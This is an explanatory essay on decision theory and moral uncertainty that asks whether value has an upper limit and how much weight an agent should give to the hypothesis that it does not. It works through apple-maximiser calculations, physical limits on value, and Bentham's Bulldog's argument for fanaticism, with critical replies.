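# Bounded and unbounded utility: how much weight to give the hypothesis that value has no upper limit

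## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how to choose when one does not know what a choice will lead to. Ethics includes judging how good the possible results would be. Both subjects bear on the question of whether there is a level of goodness that no outcome could exceed. Value is bounded if there is such a level and unbounded if there is not. An agent may be unable to tell which is true and still have to act.

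*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (2025), a blog post by Bentham's Bulldog, illustrates the problem with a simplified example of an agent whose only aim is for there to be as many apples as possible. The agent is unsure which of two theories is true. On one, there is no limit to how many apples anyone could create, and on the other, there can be at most 100 trillion. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the agent should care mostly about the theory without a limit, because only there is the possible gain unlimited, and suspects that value is like apples in this respect.

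The apples can be replaced with whatever matters morally, such as happy lives. Suppose someone is unsure whether there is a limit to how much good there can be. Should she act mostly as if there were no limit, even if she thinks it more likely than not that there is one? The capped hypothesis is that there is a limit, and the uncapped hypothesis is that there is none. Both names are incomplete until we specify what the limit would apply to, and it is easy to switch between answers without noticing.

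### Credence, prospects and expected value

A credence is how probable an agent takes a hypothesis to be, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who believes a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. A prospect, also called a gamble or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A sure thing is a prospect with a single outcome, which has probability 1.

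Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, set out the standard way of putting a number on a prospect, which is to calculate its expected value. This is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. If a prospect gives some good with probability p and otherwise nothing, its expected value is p times the value of that good.

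Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, offers a small example. An agent who wants dollars can have $49 for sure, or can toss a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 dollars, which is one more than 49. Expected value theory is the rule that one should always choose the prospect with the highest expected value, so on that theory the agent should toss the coin. (The word "expected" can mislead. Nobody who tosses this coin will ever walk away with $50; the figure is an average over what might happen.)

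### Three places for a limit

The simplest place for a limit is the quantity, meaning the thing one counts before passing any judgement on its worth. Let n be the number of apples that the agent's efforts would produce if nothing stood in the way, and let K be the largest number that can exist. The agent then gets

min(n, K),

which is whichever of the two numbers is smaller. With K at 100 trillion, a plan that would otherwise have yielded 300 trillion apples yields 100 trillion. This is a hard cap: every apple up to the limit counts in full, and past the limit there are no more apples to count. It is a claim about the physical world, and it leaves open how good apples are.

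A limit can also sit on the value of the quantity. Suppose there can be as many apples as you like, but each new one adds a little less good than the one before. A value function gives how good each outcome is, and one that behaves in this way is

M(1 − e^(−n/M)),

where n is now the number of apples that actually exist, M is the limit and e is the constant 2.718... used in describing growth and decay. The formula is scaled so that the first apple adds almost exactly 1. As the pile grows, the term e^(−n/M) shrinks towards zero and the whole expression creeps up towards M. It never arrives. Mathematicians call such a limit an asymptote. If there is no limit at all, and every apple adds as much as the first, the value function is just

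n.

The table gives all three formulas with K and M both set at 1,000.

| Apples (n) | Hard cap: min(n, K) | Asymptote: M(1 − e^(−n/M)) | No limit: n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 993 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | just under 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The three columns are nearly the same for small piles but very different for large ones, so someone who has only dealt with tens of apples could not easily tell which column describes her own values.

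A bounded function never exceeds some fixed finite number, whether or not it ever reaches that number, so "bounded" covers both the hard cap and the asymptote. (The full definition, which Baker gives, also requires a floor, but the apple question is about the ceiling.) *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online post defending bounded utility, treats "bounded" as equivalent to having a maximum and a minimum value. This is not quite right, because the asymptotic curve has no maximum. A bigger pile of apples is always better, though by an amount that soon becomes too small to care about.

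Diminishing returns make value bounded only if they diminish fast enough. Suppose the value of n apples is the square root of n. Each apple adds less than the last, so a hundred apples are worth 10 and ten thousand are worth only 100. But the total value still has no upper limit, because with enough apples it exceeds any given number.

The remaining place for a limit is the utility of value. "Utility" here has its technical sense from decision theory, though philosophers often use the word to mean happiness or welfare. An agent's utility function is one whose expectation ranks prospects as she ranks them. It therefore reflects her attitude to risk as well as how good she takes the outcomes to be.

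Plenty of sensible people would take the $49 over the coin toss, and they need not be confused about the arithmetic. They may think that $100 is exactly a hundred times as good as $1 and still prefer not to gamble. Expected value theory rules out this preference, but expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, allows it. On that theory, one maximises the expectation of utility, and Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* points out that utility can be any increasing function of value, including a bounded one. If the value of x dollars is x, and utility again follows the asymptotic formula with M at 1,000, then the sure $49 has a utility of about 47.8. The coin toss has half the utility of $100, which is about 47.6, so the agent keeps the $49.

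Beckstead and Thomas call aversion to risk in value itself "pure" risk aversion. With a bounded utility function, it becomes extreme when the stakes are high. Value can increase without limit, but beyond some point the agent will accept hardly any extra risk to gain more of it.

A limit on value and a limit on utility can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose Anna and Ben are choosing among gambles for apples. Anna believes that the value of apples levels off towards 1,000, and she maximises expected value. Ben believes that every apple adds as much value as the last, but he is averse to risk, and his utility levels off towards 1,000 along the same curve. They rank every gamble identically, so their choices cannot reveal their only disagreement, which is whether the second thousand apples would improve the world as much as the first.

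Whether Anna and Ben really disagree depends on whether it makes sense to say how much better one outcome is than another, apart from the risks an agent would run to get it. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, warns that some theories provide such a scale and others do not. The usual foundation for expected utility theory does not use one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, it starts from a few structural conditions on choices among prospects and proves that some utility function fits any set of choices that meets them. The utilities are whatever numbers make the expected utility formula fit those choices, and the proof does not require that they measure goodness. A philosopher who thinks "how much better" means nothing beyond these utilities will see no disagreement between Anna and Ben, while one who thinks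 goodness comes in amounts that don't depend on choices about risk will see a large one.

### Unbounded does not mean infinite

Unbounded value is different from infinite value, and many of the problems that come with infinite value do not arise merely because value has no upper limit.

Baker notes that a value function can be unbounded even if it assigns a finite value to everything. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives the example of a function that counts paper clips. The function is unbounded because one more clip can always be added, but its value is finite for any heap of clips.

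Beckstead and Thomas define the value of some type of good as unbounded above if, for any finite amount of it and any number, another finite amount is more than that many times as valuable. This definition involves infinity only in the harmless sense that there is no largest number.

Some moral views also allow infinite value. Baker's example is total welfarism, on which the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it. Adding happy people one at a time raises the total without limit, though it is finite at each step. On the same view, a world that already contains infinitely many equally happy people has infinite value. Whether such a world is possible is a separate question from whether value levels off as finite populations grow.

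A prospect can have no largest outcome and still have a finite expected value. Another commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines a universe with an unknown number of planets, each worth 1. The probability is one half that there is one planet, a quarter that there are two, an eighth that there are three, and so on. Any number of planets is possible, but the probabilities fall so fast that the expected value is only 2. With other probabilities, the expected value may not be finite even though every outcome is, as in the St Petersburg game, an imaginary lottery.

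### Uncertainty about morality itself

The apple-maximiser has factual uncertainty, because it knows what it wants but not how much of it the world can hold. Someone who wonders whether the value of happy lives levels off has moral uncertainty, meaning that she has some credence in each of several conflicting moral theories. She could know every fact about how many people there can be and remain just as unsure. Uncertainty about whether utility has a limit is harder to classify, because it concerns how to weigh chances, which one may regard as part of morality or as a requirement of rationality.

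One prominent proposal for choosing under moral uncertainty extends the method of expected value from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about moral theories. An option's "choiceworthiness" according to a theory is how strongly the theory favours it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of these strengths across theories, weighted by the person's credence in each. The proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

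Baker gives the example of an agent who has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics, on which lying is a grave wrong, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which a lie that saves everyone some slight awkwardness is a good idea. Suppose, for illustration, that telling the truth rates 10 on the Kantian theory and 1 on the utilitarian one, while lying rates −100 and 2. Truth-telling then has an expected choiceworthiness of 10/3 + 2/3 = 4, and lying has −100/3 + 4/3 = −32. The agent should tell the truth, although she thinks it twice as likely as not that she ought to lie, because much more is at stake on the Kantian theory.

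The sum makes sense only if the Kantian's 10 and the utilitarian's 2 are in the same unit. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), MacAskill and Ord argue for the rule only where the theories measure differences in choiceworthiness and those measurements can be compared across theories. A unit that allows this comparison is called a common scale.

The last term is fanaticism, which in this literature is the name of a thesis and not necessarily an insult. It is the view that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, some outcome is so good that having that probability of getting it is better than the sure good. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view "recklessness". Bentham's Bulldog illustrates it with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy people, but Russell defines it only for finite goods, and the finite version is the one that bears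 on whether value has a limit.

For an agent who maximises expected value, fanaticism holds exactly when value is unbounded above. Let the sure good be worth v and let the probability be p. If value is unbounded, some outcome is worth more than v/p, so a chance p of that outcome has an expected value greater than v. If value is bounded, then for some choices of v and p no outcome is worth that much. On the asymptotic curve with its limit at 1,000, for example, a thousand apples for certain are worth 632, while a one-in-ten chance of any number of apples is worth less than 100. If every apple adds the same value, the one-in-ten chance is better than the certain thousand once the prize exceeds ten thousand apples.

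## When the number of apples may have a limit

The apple-maximiser cares only about how many apples exist, so each apple counts equally whether or not their number has a limit. The agent can therefore include both hypotheses in one calculation without first working out how to compare value between them. The calculations below assume that it maximises the expected number of apples and that apples cost nothing to make.

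### What one more apple is worth

An agent that tries to make n apples gets min(n, K), as before, but now it does not know the cap K. The first apple appears if K is at least 1, the second if K is at least 2, and in general the k-th appears if K is at least k. So the k-th apple adds P(K ≥ k) to the expected total, where P(K ≥ k) is the agent's credence that the cap is k or higher. An attempt to make n apples therefore yields, on average,

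P(K ≥ 1) + P(K ≥ 2) + ... + P(K ≥ n).

Suppose the agent thinks the cap is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and it tries for three apples. It has a credence of 1 in getting the first apple, 2/3 in getting the second and 1/3 in getting the third. These credences add up to 2, which is also the average of the three possible results (one, two or three apples).

Raising the target from n − 1 to n adds only the last term of the sum. Planning for the n-th apple is therefore worth P(K ≥ n) of an apple, where P(K ≥ n) is the agent's credence that the cap is at least n.

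If there is no cap, the n-th apple is possible however large n is. So an agent with credence q that there is no cap values every planned apple at no less than q times a certain one. If q is 0.2, an apple far beyond every cap the agent takes seriously is still worth a fifth of a certain apple. Bentham's Bulldog claims that an apple-maximiser should care mostly about the theory without a limit. This is right for apples past 100 trillion, where only that theory adds to the expected number. Below 100 trillion, both theories allow every apple, and the uncapped one gets no more weight than the agent's credence in it.

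### A certain 100 trillion, or a chance of more

Suppose the agent has credence q that there is no cap and credence 1 − q that the cap is 10^14 (100 trillion) apples. It can have 10^14 apples for sure, or it can try a method that has a 1% chance of working, whether or not there is a cap. If the method works, it makes 10^18 apples if there is no cap and 10^14 if there is one. If it fails, there are no apples.

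| | No cap (credence q) | Cap of 10^14 (credence 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Gamble (expected apples) | 10^16 | 10^12 |

The gamble has the higher expectation when

q × 10^16 + (1 − q) × 10^12 > 10^14.

Dividing through by 10^12 gives 10,000q + 1 − q > 100, so 9,999q > 99, and the gamble wins when q exceeds 1/101.

The threshold is so low because the agent stands to gain a hundred times as much as it stands to lose. The gamble is better than the sure thing by 9.9 × 10^15 apples if there is no cap, and worse by 9.9 × 10^13 if there is one. The agent should therefore gamble if the odds in favour of there being no cap are better than 1 to 100.

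An agent that is 98% sure of the cap should therefore give up a guaranteed 100 trillion apples for a gamble that has a 99% chance of leaving it with nothing. If its q is just above 1/101, its chance of getting 10^18 apples is about one in 10,000.

A bigger prize lowers the threshold further. If the prize is N apples with probability p, and the sure thing is C apples, where C is also the possible cap, then the gamble wins when

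q > (1 − p)C / (p(N − C)).

For a prize of 10^24 apples at the same 1% chance, a credence of about one in a hundred million is enough. For any q above zero, some prize would make the gamble worth taking.

But a low q can justify gambling only if a large enough prize is available. An agent whose q is one in a thousand, and whose best gamble is a 1% chance of 10^18 apples, should keep the sure 100 trillion. If that gamble had only a one-in-a-million chance of working, even an agent certain that apples had no limit should turn it down, because the expected yield would be only 10^12 apples.

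### Only differences count

The uncapped hypothesis mattered so much in this example because one of the options could pass the cap. Suppose instead that the agent must choose between a million apples for sure and a 60% chance of two million. The gamble has an expected yield of 1.2 million apples whether or not there is a cap of 100 trillion. Since q makes no difference to the comparison, the agent has no reason to think about caps.

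It can make sense for an agent to act as if the number of apples is capped even when it thinks there is probably no cap. Suppose that any cap would come from a shortage of soil, and that the agent can either plant carefully or plant fast and ruin nine tenths of the soil. If soil is unlimited, the ruin doesn't matter, and fast planting yields 210 trillion apples while careful planting yields 200 trillion. If soil is limited, fast planting yields only 10 trillion apples while careful planting yields 100 trillion.

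Fast planting gains 10 trillion apples in the first case and loses 90 trillion in the second, so it has the higher expectation only if q is above 0.9. An agent with q at 0.8 expects 180 trillion apples from careful planting and 170 trillion from fast planting. It should plant carefully, just as it would if it were certain of the cap, although it thinks the cap unlikely and although both methods would produce more apples without one. (The formula with P(K ≥ k) does not apply directly here, because it assumes that the agent's plan leaves the cap where it was.)

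Under each hypothesis, then, only the difference between the available options matters, not the total number of apples in the world. If an uncapped world also contained 10^30 apples on a planet the agent could never affect, those apples would be there whichever option it chose, so they would cancel out of the comparison.

### Credence spread over many caps

The agent need not consider only one possible cap. It might be certain that there is a limit but have no idea where it is. As it raises its target, its expected number of apples then climbs towards the expected value of the cap, K. That value is finite only if the agent's credence falls fast enough as the caps get higher.

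Suppose the possible caps are 100 trillion, 1,000 trillion and so on, each ten times the one before. On a steep spread, the agent's credence in each cap is a twentieth of its credence in the one before, and on a shallow spread it is half. Each cap's contribution to the expected value of K is the cap multiplied by the agent's credence in it.

| Cap (trillions) | Steep: credence | Steep: adds (trillions) | Shallow: credence | Shallow: adds (trillions) |
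|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0475 | 47.5 | 0.25 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 0.002375 | 23.75 | 0.125 | 1,250 |
| 100,000 | 0.00011875 | about 11.9 | 0.0625 | 6,250 |

On the steep spread, each row adds half as much as the row above, and the total over all possible caps is 190 trillion. On the shallow spread, each row adds five times as much as the row above, and the total has no limit. The dividing line is a credence that falls to a tenth of its previous value at each step. Every row then adds 90 trillion, so the total still has no limit.

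The sum of the terms P(K ≥ k) follows the same pattern. If the credence that there is room for the k-th apple is 1/k, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that a target of a million apples yields only about 14 on average. If the credence is 1/k², the average stays below 1.65 however high the target is.

So the expected value of K is finite on the steep spread, although the agent can't rule out any higher cap, and infinite on the shallow one, although the agent is certain that there is a cap. (Infinite expectations lead to paradoxes, which some philosophers take as a reason for bounding utility.)

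With a fixed target, the expected yield is always finite, since nobody who tries for n apples gets more than n. But its size depends heavily on the spread. An attempt to make 100,000 trillion apples has an expected yield of about 179 trillion on the steep spread and 14,050 trillion on the shallow one.

An agent may also be unsure which spread it should have. If it gives the shallow one a weight of a thousandth and the steep one the rest, the expected value of K is infinite again, because a thousandth of a total that grows without limit also grows without limit. The same is true if it has any fixed positive credence that there is no cap. So the agent can keep its expectation finite only by giving no weight to the alternatives that would make it infinite, however plausible it finds the steep spread.

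### What physics allows

The discussion so far has taken the agent's credences as given. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that human decisions can bring about only a finite amount of value unless current physics is wrong in some quite specific ways. They assume that there is a single universe governed by the laws of physics as we know them, and that anyone who values anything is a physical being.

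Their argument begins with the expansion of the universe, which is speeding up. Most galaxies are moving away too fast for anything leaving Earth ever to catch them, even at the speed of light. The reachable region extends about 14.5 billion light years from Earth and is shrinking. It contains a finite amount of matter.

Time is limited as well. According to the theories Sandberg and Manheim rely on, ordinary matter eventually decays and black holes evaporate, leaving isolated particles that cannot support life or computation. The speed of light also limits how fast a civilisation can expand before then, so the amount of matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of the time elapsed. If world output grew at 2% a year, it would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years, but humanity would still be confined to the Milky Way.

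Finally, according to a standard result in physics, a region of finite size and energy can store only a finite amount of information. For the reachable universe, the limit is roughly 10^122 bits, so it can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. If someone ranks all those states from worst to best, the best is a finite number of steps above the worst.

This is meant to cover even people who call some good infinitely valuable. For example, someone might refuse to trade one human life for any number of bananas. If there can be at most M bananas, then giving each banana a value of 1 and each life a value of M + 1 reproduces all her choices between sure outcomes, without infinite numbers.

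The conclusion is that there is a limit on what can be achieved, which leaves open whether value itself would level off if more could be achieved.

Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the mass of the Milky Way would make about 2 × 10^43 bananas of 150 grams each, or about as many apples. Only about 6.5% of that mass is ordinary matter, which by itself would make about 10^42 apples. The 10^18 apples in the gamble would weigh about one forty-millionth as much as the Earth. A cap of 10^42 apples would not affect that choice, because none of the options comes near it. Someone who thinks the number of apples cannot exceed 100 trillion needs a reason other than the galaxy's mass.

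### Whether any limit is certain

Current physics could turn out to be false, as many successful theories have. Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot refute this, but they give two reasons to doubt that new physics would remove the limit. New theories mostly build on old ones, and the big changes have tended to tighten the limits on what can happen. Relativity, for example, allows fewer kinds of motion than Newton's mechanics did, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can measure or control.

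Settlement could go on forever only if the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating and matter lasted indefinitely, both contrary to current theories. Sandberg and Manheim think this is improbable but still allow a very small, non-zero probability that the laws of physics permit infinities.

A more general reply is that no finite limit deserves complete certainty, since it seems dogmatic to give no credence to there being room for one more apple. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how fast credence should fall as the number of apples rises. An agent with the steep spread accepts the reply in full and still has a finite expectation. An infinite expectation requires a further claim, either that credence falls slowly or that it never drops below some positive level because there may be no cap at all.

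A commenter on Manheim's online post *The Upper Limit of Value*, which announced the paper, takes the second course. The commenter gives a probability of more than 0.1% that physics is mistaken in a way that allows infinities, and says that this alone makes expected value infinite. The commenter thinks one in a thousand is far too large to ignore, even if someone proposes ignoring extremely small probabilities.

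Sandberg and Manheim argue that some probabilities are too small to use. They imagine Robert, who turns down a guaranteed dollar for a 10^−100 chance of winning $100 billion. If he really assigns that probability, no bank statement or newspaper report could convince him that he had won. Even evidence favouring a win by odds of 10^50 to 1 would be far too weak. They say it would be absurd to choose something one could never come to believe had happened, and they suggest ignoring any probability so low that no possible evidence could overcome it.

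But the floor they propose is one divided by the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, and that number has more than 10^122 digits. Credences of one in a thousand and one in a googol are both far above it. The floor therefore doesn't answer the commenter, and the paper concedes in its conclusion that any probability that the argument is wrong would make expected value infinite.

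This concession is about infinite value, which is a stronger assumption than the absence of a cap. Suppose the agent has a credence of one in a thousand that there is no cap, and otherwise believes in a cap of 2 × 10^43 apples. Every plan with a finite target still has a finite expectation, and each apple past the cap is worth a thousandth of an apple. If the agent can either fill the galaxy with apples for sure or take a 1% chance at a larger number, then by the formula above it should gamble only if the larger number is more than about 99,000 times what the galaxy can hold. An agent that can't attempt anything on that scale can share the commenter's doubts about physics and still act exactly as it would without them.

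Commenters on the LessWrong version of *The Upper Limit of Value* suggest ways that someone might have such an option. Black holes may give rise to new universes, in which case making more black holes would make more universes. Or our universe may be a simulation, and what we do could affect the larger world outside it. Manheim replies that the second suggestion requires both that we live in a simulation and that we can influence whoever runs it, so anyone who cared about total expected value would be staking all of it on that combination. He replies similarly to the reader with the 0.1% credence, adding that it seems hard to neglect the vast finite value that almost certainly exists. He explains why the conclusion is uncomfortable but doesn't identify a mistake in the calculation.

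Sandberg and Manheim give a reason to doubt that the sum should settle the matter. People often defend maximising expected value by pointing to the long run. Someone might prefer a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200, but if she expects many such choices, taking the risk each time becomes more attractive, because the wins and losses tend to average out. Similarly, an agent that faced many gambles like the one with 10^18 apples could expect about one in a hundred of them to work. But whether apples have a cap depends on which laws of physics are true, and the answer is the same in every gamble, so repetition can't average out that uncertainty. The appeal to the long run therefore gives the agent no reason to bet that there is no cap. If the agent should weigh that bet by its expected value, there must be some other reason to do so.

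## From apples to value: the argument step by step

Unlike the apple-maximiser, someone who wonders whether value has a limit is unsure how much the things she cares about are worth. Applying the apple result to her requires a further argument, versions of which have circulated since at least 2008.

### From a question to an argument

An early version of the argument appears in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* (2008), a blog post that rejects an argument that every rational agent must have bounded utility. The commenter, whom someone later addresses as Peter, notes that people can't learn their utility functions by introspection. He asks whether, if he isn't absolutely certain that his is bounded, he should assume that it is unbounded, "since there is much more at stake in this case".

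Other commenters on *Trust in Bayes* hesitate. One replies that it "feels wrong" and asks whether anyone is certain enough, with a probability of one minus 1/(6 × 10^23), that atoms don't feel joy and suffering. Twelve grams of carbon contain roughly 6 × 10^23 atoms, so anyone less certain than that should expect, on average, more than one feeling atom in a lump that size. It would be absurd to rearrange one's life around the welfare of carbon, which suggests that something is wrong with reasoning from stakes alone. Another commenter avoids this result by claiming to be 100% certain that atoms feel nothing, which leaves no room for doubt.

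Another reply comes from someone who once thought their own utility was unbounded and later decided it was probably bounded. Changing their mind made no difference to how they lived, as one would expect if none of their choices involved amounts large enough for the two hypotheses to imply different decisions.

In 2011 the thought came up again, in an online discussion of an imaginary wager. A stranger says that he may be a god. If you send him a dollar, he will toss a coin until it lands heads and reward you with an amount of utility that doubles with every tails. Each extra tails halves the probability and doubles the reward, so every possible run adds the same amount to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. He is almost certainly not a god, but a tiny probability multiplied by infinity is still infinite. The inventor of the wager concluded that anyone with unbounded utility should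 send him all their money. (By June 2011 nobody had sent any.)

One commenter replied that people with bounded utility were not safe either, because of "goal uncertainty". Even if someone thinks her utility is extremely unlikely to be unbounded, she must still multiply that small probability by infinity. The commenter concluded that nobody could be certain enough of having bounded utility to justify keeping the money.

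Both of these comments concern a person's own utility function. In December 2025, Bentham's Bulldog applied the idea to moral value and replaced the remark about stakes with a chain of comparisons. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) had already used similar reasoning as an objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness, and so had Baker, who compares a moral theory with enormous stakes to the mugger in Pascal's Mugging. The mugger promises an astronomical amount of value in return for your wallet, and an expected value maximiser who can't rule the promise out seems to have to hand it over. Similarly, a theory with high enough stakes can determine what an agent does even if she hardly believes it. Baker takes this as a reason to doubt the decision rule, while Bentham's Bulldog accepts the result.

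### Deals A, B and C

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that value is bounded. Bentham's Bulldog asks her to compare three deals, each of which pays nothing if its condition is false:

- **A:** if value is bounded, she gets 50,000 units of value.
- **B:** if value is unbounded, she gets 10 billion units of value.
- **C:** if value is unbounded, she gets a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value. (A googol is 10^100.)

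With its assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent has some credence that value is unbounded.
2. It makes sense for a payoff to depend on whether value is bounded.
3. B is better than A.
4. If value is unbounded, any chance of infinite value is better than any finite amount, so C is better than B.
5. If C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
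6. Therefore C is better than A.

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that anyone with a significant degree of moral uncertainty will always prefer arbitrarily small chances of arbitrarily large rewards.

The claim that B beats A is the most disputed premise, because it requires comparing a unit of value under one hypothesis with a unit under the other. The other premises are worth testing on the assumption that this one is true.

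### Some credence that value is unbounded

Total welfarism, which makes value unbounded, is a coherent view with serious defenders. Baker argues that this is enough to defeat any attempt to escape fanaticism by bounding value. An agent who finds bounded theories more plausible still has some credence in an unbounded one, which then enters her calculation.

She could try to rule it out by argument. Baker considers an argument that starts from the claim that every moral theory worth including is bounded if and only if every rational person's utility function is bounded. Some decision theorists hold that every rational person's utility function is bounded, which would imply that every such theory is bounded. Baker replies that it seems perfectly rational to value each happy day of life as much as the last and to be neutral about risk when pursuing such days. Someone who does so has unbounded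 utility. This may not refute the decision theorists, but it makes it hard to be certain that they are right, and ruling out unbounded value requires certainty. An agent who is 99% sure that a proof of boundedness succeeds may still have a credence of up to 1% that value is unbounded.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that moral anti-realists should also have some credence in unbounded value, even though there may be no moral fact to be unsure about if morality only expresses our preferences. An anti-realist may be mistaken about what she cares about most deeply, anti-realism may be false, or the correct version of anti-realism may allow for moral error. He adds that the argument also works for preferences, since someone unsure whether they care about a thing without limit or only up to a point should, on average, care about it a lot.

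How much this moves an anti-realist depends on what it means to care without limit. One commenter on *Trust in Bayes* holds that preferring one thing to another is simply being disposed to choose it, perhaps given more knowledge. On that account, a person who would still turn C down after full reflection hasn't overlooked anything about her preferences, because her refusal is part of what makes her utility bounded. The argument can affect her only while she is unsure what she would choose on reflection. The possibility that anti-realism is false doesn't depend on her dispositions in this way, but it requires comparing how much something matters to her with how much it would matter if there were moral facts.

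### Payoffs that depend on a moral fact

An ordinary bet needs an event that both sides can check, such as the result of a race. Nobody could settle a bet on whether value is bounded, so a reader may wonder what A, B and C offer.

Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, describes a choice that makes sense of them. Raphael has a pill that can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of Baldwin, a donkey. He is unsure whether human pain matters more than animal pain. If it does, helping Martha is better, and if it doesn't, helping Baldwin is better. The pill's physical effects are the same either way, but how much good it does depends on a moral fact. Deal A can likewise be an option that would be worth 50,000 units if value is bounded.

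A person can sensibly give some credence to value being unbounded even if basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. One might object that if value is in fact bounded, it is then bounded in every possible world, so B yields its reward in none of them. In the same way, though, the billionth digit of pi could not have been different, and someone who has not worked it out can still sensibly give a credence of one in ten to its being a 7.

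More strangely, each deal has value on only one hypothesis, whereas almost anything worth doing has some value on both. But an ordinary choice can still be broken down into deals like these. Suppose that every happy life adds 1 unit if value is unbounded. If value is bounded, suppose that the value of n lives follows the asymptotic formula with a limit M of one million. Suppose also, for now, that a unit is worth the same on both hypotheses. The agent can either create 500,000 happy lives for sure or take a 1% chance of creating a billion.

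| | If value is bounded | If value is unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 lives for sure | 393,469 | 500,000 |
| 1% chance of a billion lives | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Better option, and by how much | Sure thing, by 383,469 | Gamble, by 9,500,000 |

Choosing between the sure thing and the gamble is like choosing between getting 383,469 units if value is bounded and getting 9.5 million units if it is unbounded. For someone with equal credence in the two hypotheses, the gamble is the better choice.

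This breakdown assumes, though Bentham's Bulldog does not say so, that an option's gain on one hypothesis must be weighed against its loss on the other in the same way, however much value the two options have in common. An agent who maximises expected value on a common scale accepts this automatically, but one who follows some other rule could prefer C to A and still choose the 500,000 lives over a long shot.

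### From unbounded to infinite

Deal C offers infinite value if value is unbounded. But value can be unbounded even if every outcome has finite value, and in that case nobody can deliver infinite value. To want C, the agent needs some credence in the further hypothesis that infinite value is possible.

Infinite value also makes it harder to show that C is better than A. In ordinary arithmetic, infinity multiplied by any positive probability is infinity, so a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value has the same expected value as a certainty of it. Baker cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's observation about Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward. Whatever a person does, she has some chance of ending up believing, so every option has infinite expected utility. Similarly, someone who takes A might still gain infinite value in some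 other way. A and C would then have the same infinite expected value, so neither would be better.

Baker also discusses a proposal to use surreal numbers, a system in which half of an infinite amount is less than the whole. A larger chance of infinite value can then be better than a smaller one, but any ordinary chance of infinite value still outweighs every finite amount.

The argument can avoid these difficulties by leaving infinity out. Suppose that, if value is unbounded, C has a one-in-a-googol chance of producing N units of value. Given that value is unbounded, C's expected value is N/10^100, which is more than B's 10 billion units if N is greater than 10^110. For any other positive probability, some prize is also large enough if value is unbounded. Wilkinson also states the question about fanaticism in finite terms.

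The finite version proves somewhat less, because a finite prize has to be large enough for the particular alternative and odds, whereas a single infinite prize would beat every finite amount at any probability. In the choice about happy lives, a one-in-a-googol chance beats the sure 500,000 only if the prize is more than about 9 × 10^105 lives.

The argument also requires that the probability not fall too fast as the prize grows. Bentham's Bulldog can stipulate this, but an agent who hears a real promise has to decide how far to believe it. Suppose her credence that anyone could deliver 2^N units of value is 4^(−N). The promise is then worth 2^N × 4^(−N) = 2^(−N) units to her, so she has less reason to accept larger promises.

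### Views that ignore tiny probabilities

Even with finite prizes, the claim that C beats B assumes that the agent should maximise expected value if value is unbounded. She may doubt this, since it might be right to ignore extremely small probabilities even if value has no limit. To cover this possibility, Bentham's Bulldog divides her credence equally among four views and offers her deals that each yield a prize under only one of them.

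| View (credence 1/4 each) | What she can get if that view is true |
|---|---|
| Value is unbounded; maximise expected utility | 500 billion units, or a one-in-a-googolplex chance of infinite value |
| Value is unbounded; ignore tiny probabilities | 50,000 units |
| Value is bounded; maximise expected utility | 50,000 units |
| Value is bounded; ignore tiny probabilities | 50,000 units |

(A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.) If the units are the same throughout, the 500 billion are worth 125 billion in expectation, and the three lots of 50,000 are together worth 37,500. The chance of infinite value is the best deal on the list, because it competes with the 500 billion only on a view that favours such long shots. Only a fanatic would prefer it to all the others, so Bentham's Bulldog concludes that the agent should act like a fanatic.

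He supports this by comparing a view that ignores tiny probabilities to discovering that those probabilities were really zero. If a risk has a 50% chance of being zero and a 50% chance of being small but enormously important, it is still important on average.

But someone who thinks she should ignore tiny probabilities can apply that rule to the choice as a whole, rather than treat it as one hypothesis among four. Her overall probability of getting infinite value is a quarter of one in a googolplex, which is far below one in a trillion, Bentham's Bulldog's example of a threshold for ignoring risks. She would therefore ignore the long shot and take the 25% chance of 500 billion units. Bentham's Bulldog calculates an expectation across all four views, and so has already rejected her rule where it would change the choice. Bostrom (2009) argues more generally in *Moral uncertainty* that one can't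 simply put moral uncertainty into expected utility theory, because many moral theories state that one should not always maximise expected utility.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers someone who thinks fanaticism has a one-in-10-billion chance of being true. If it is true, a deal gives her a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value. Her overall probability of infinite value is then one in 10^110, which is far greater than a quarter of one in a googolplex. He infers that this deal is better than the earlier long shot, and so better than everything else on the list.

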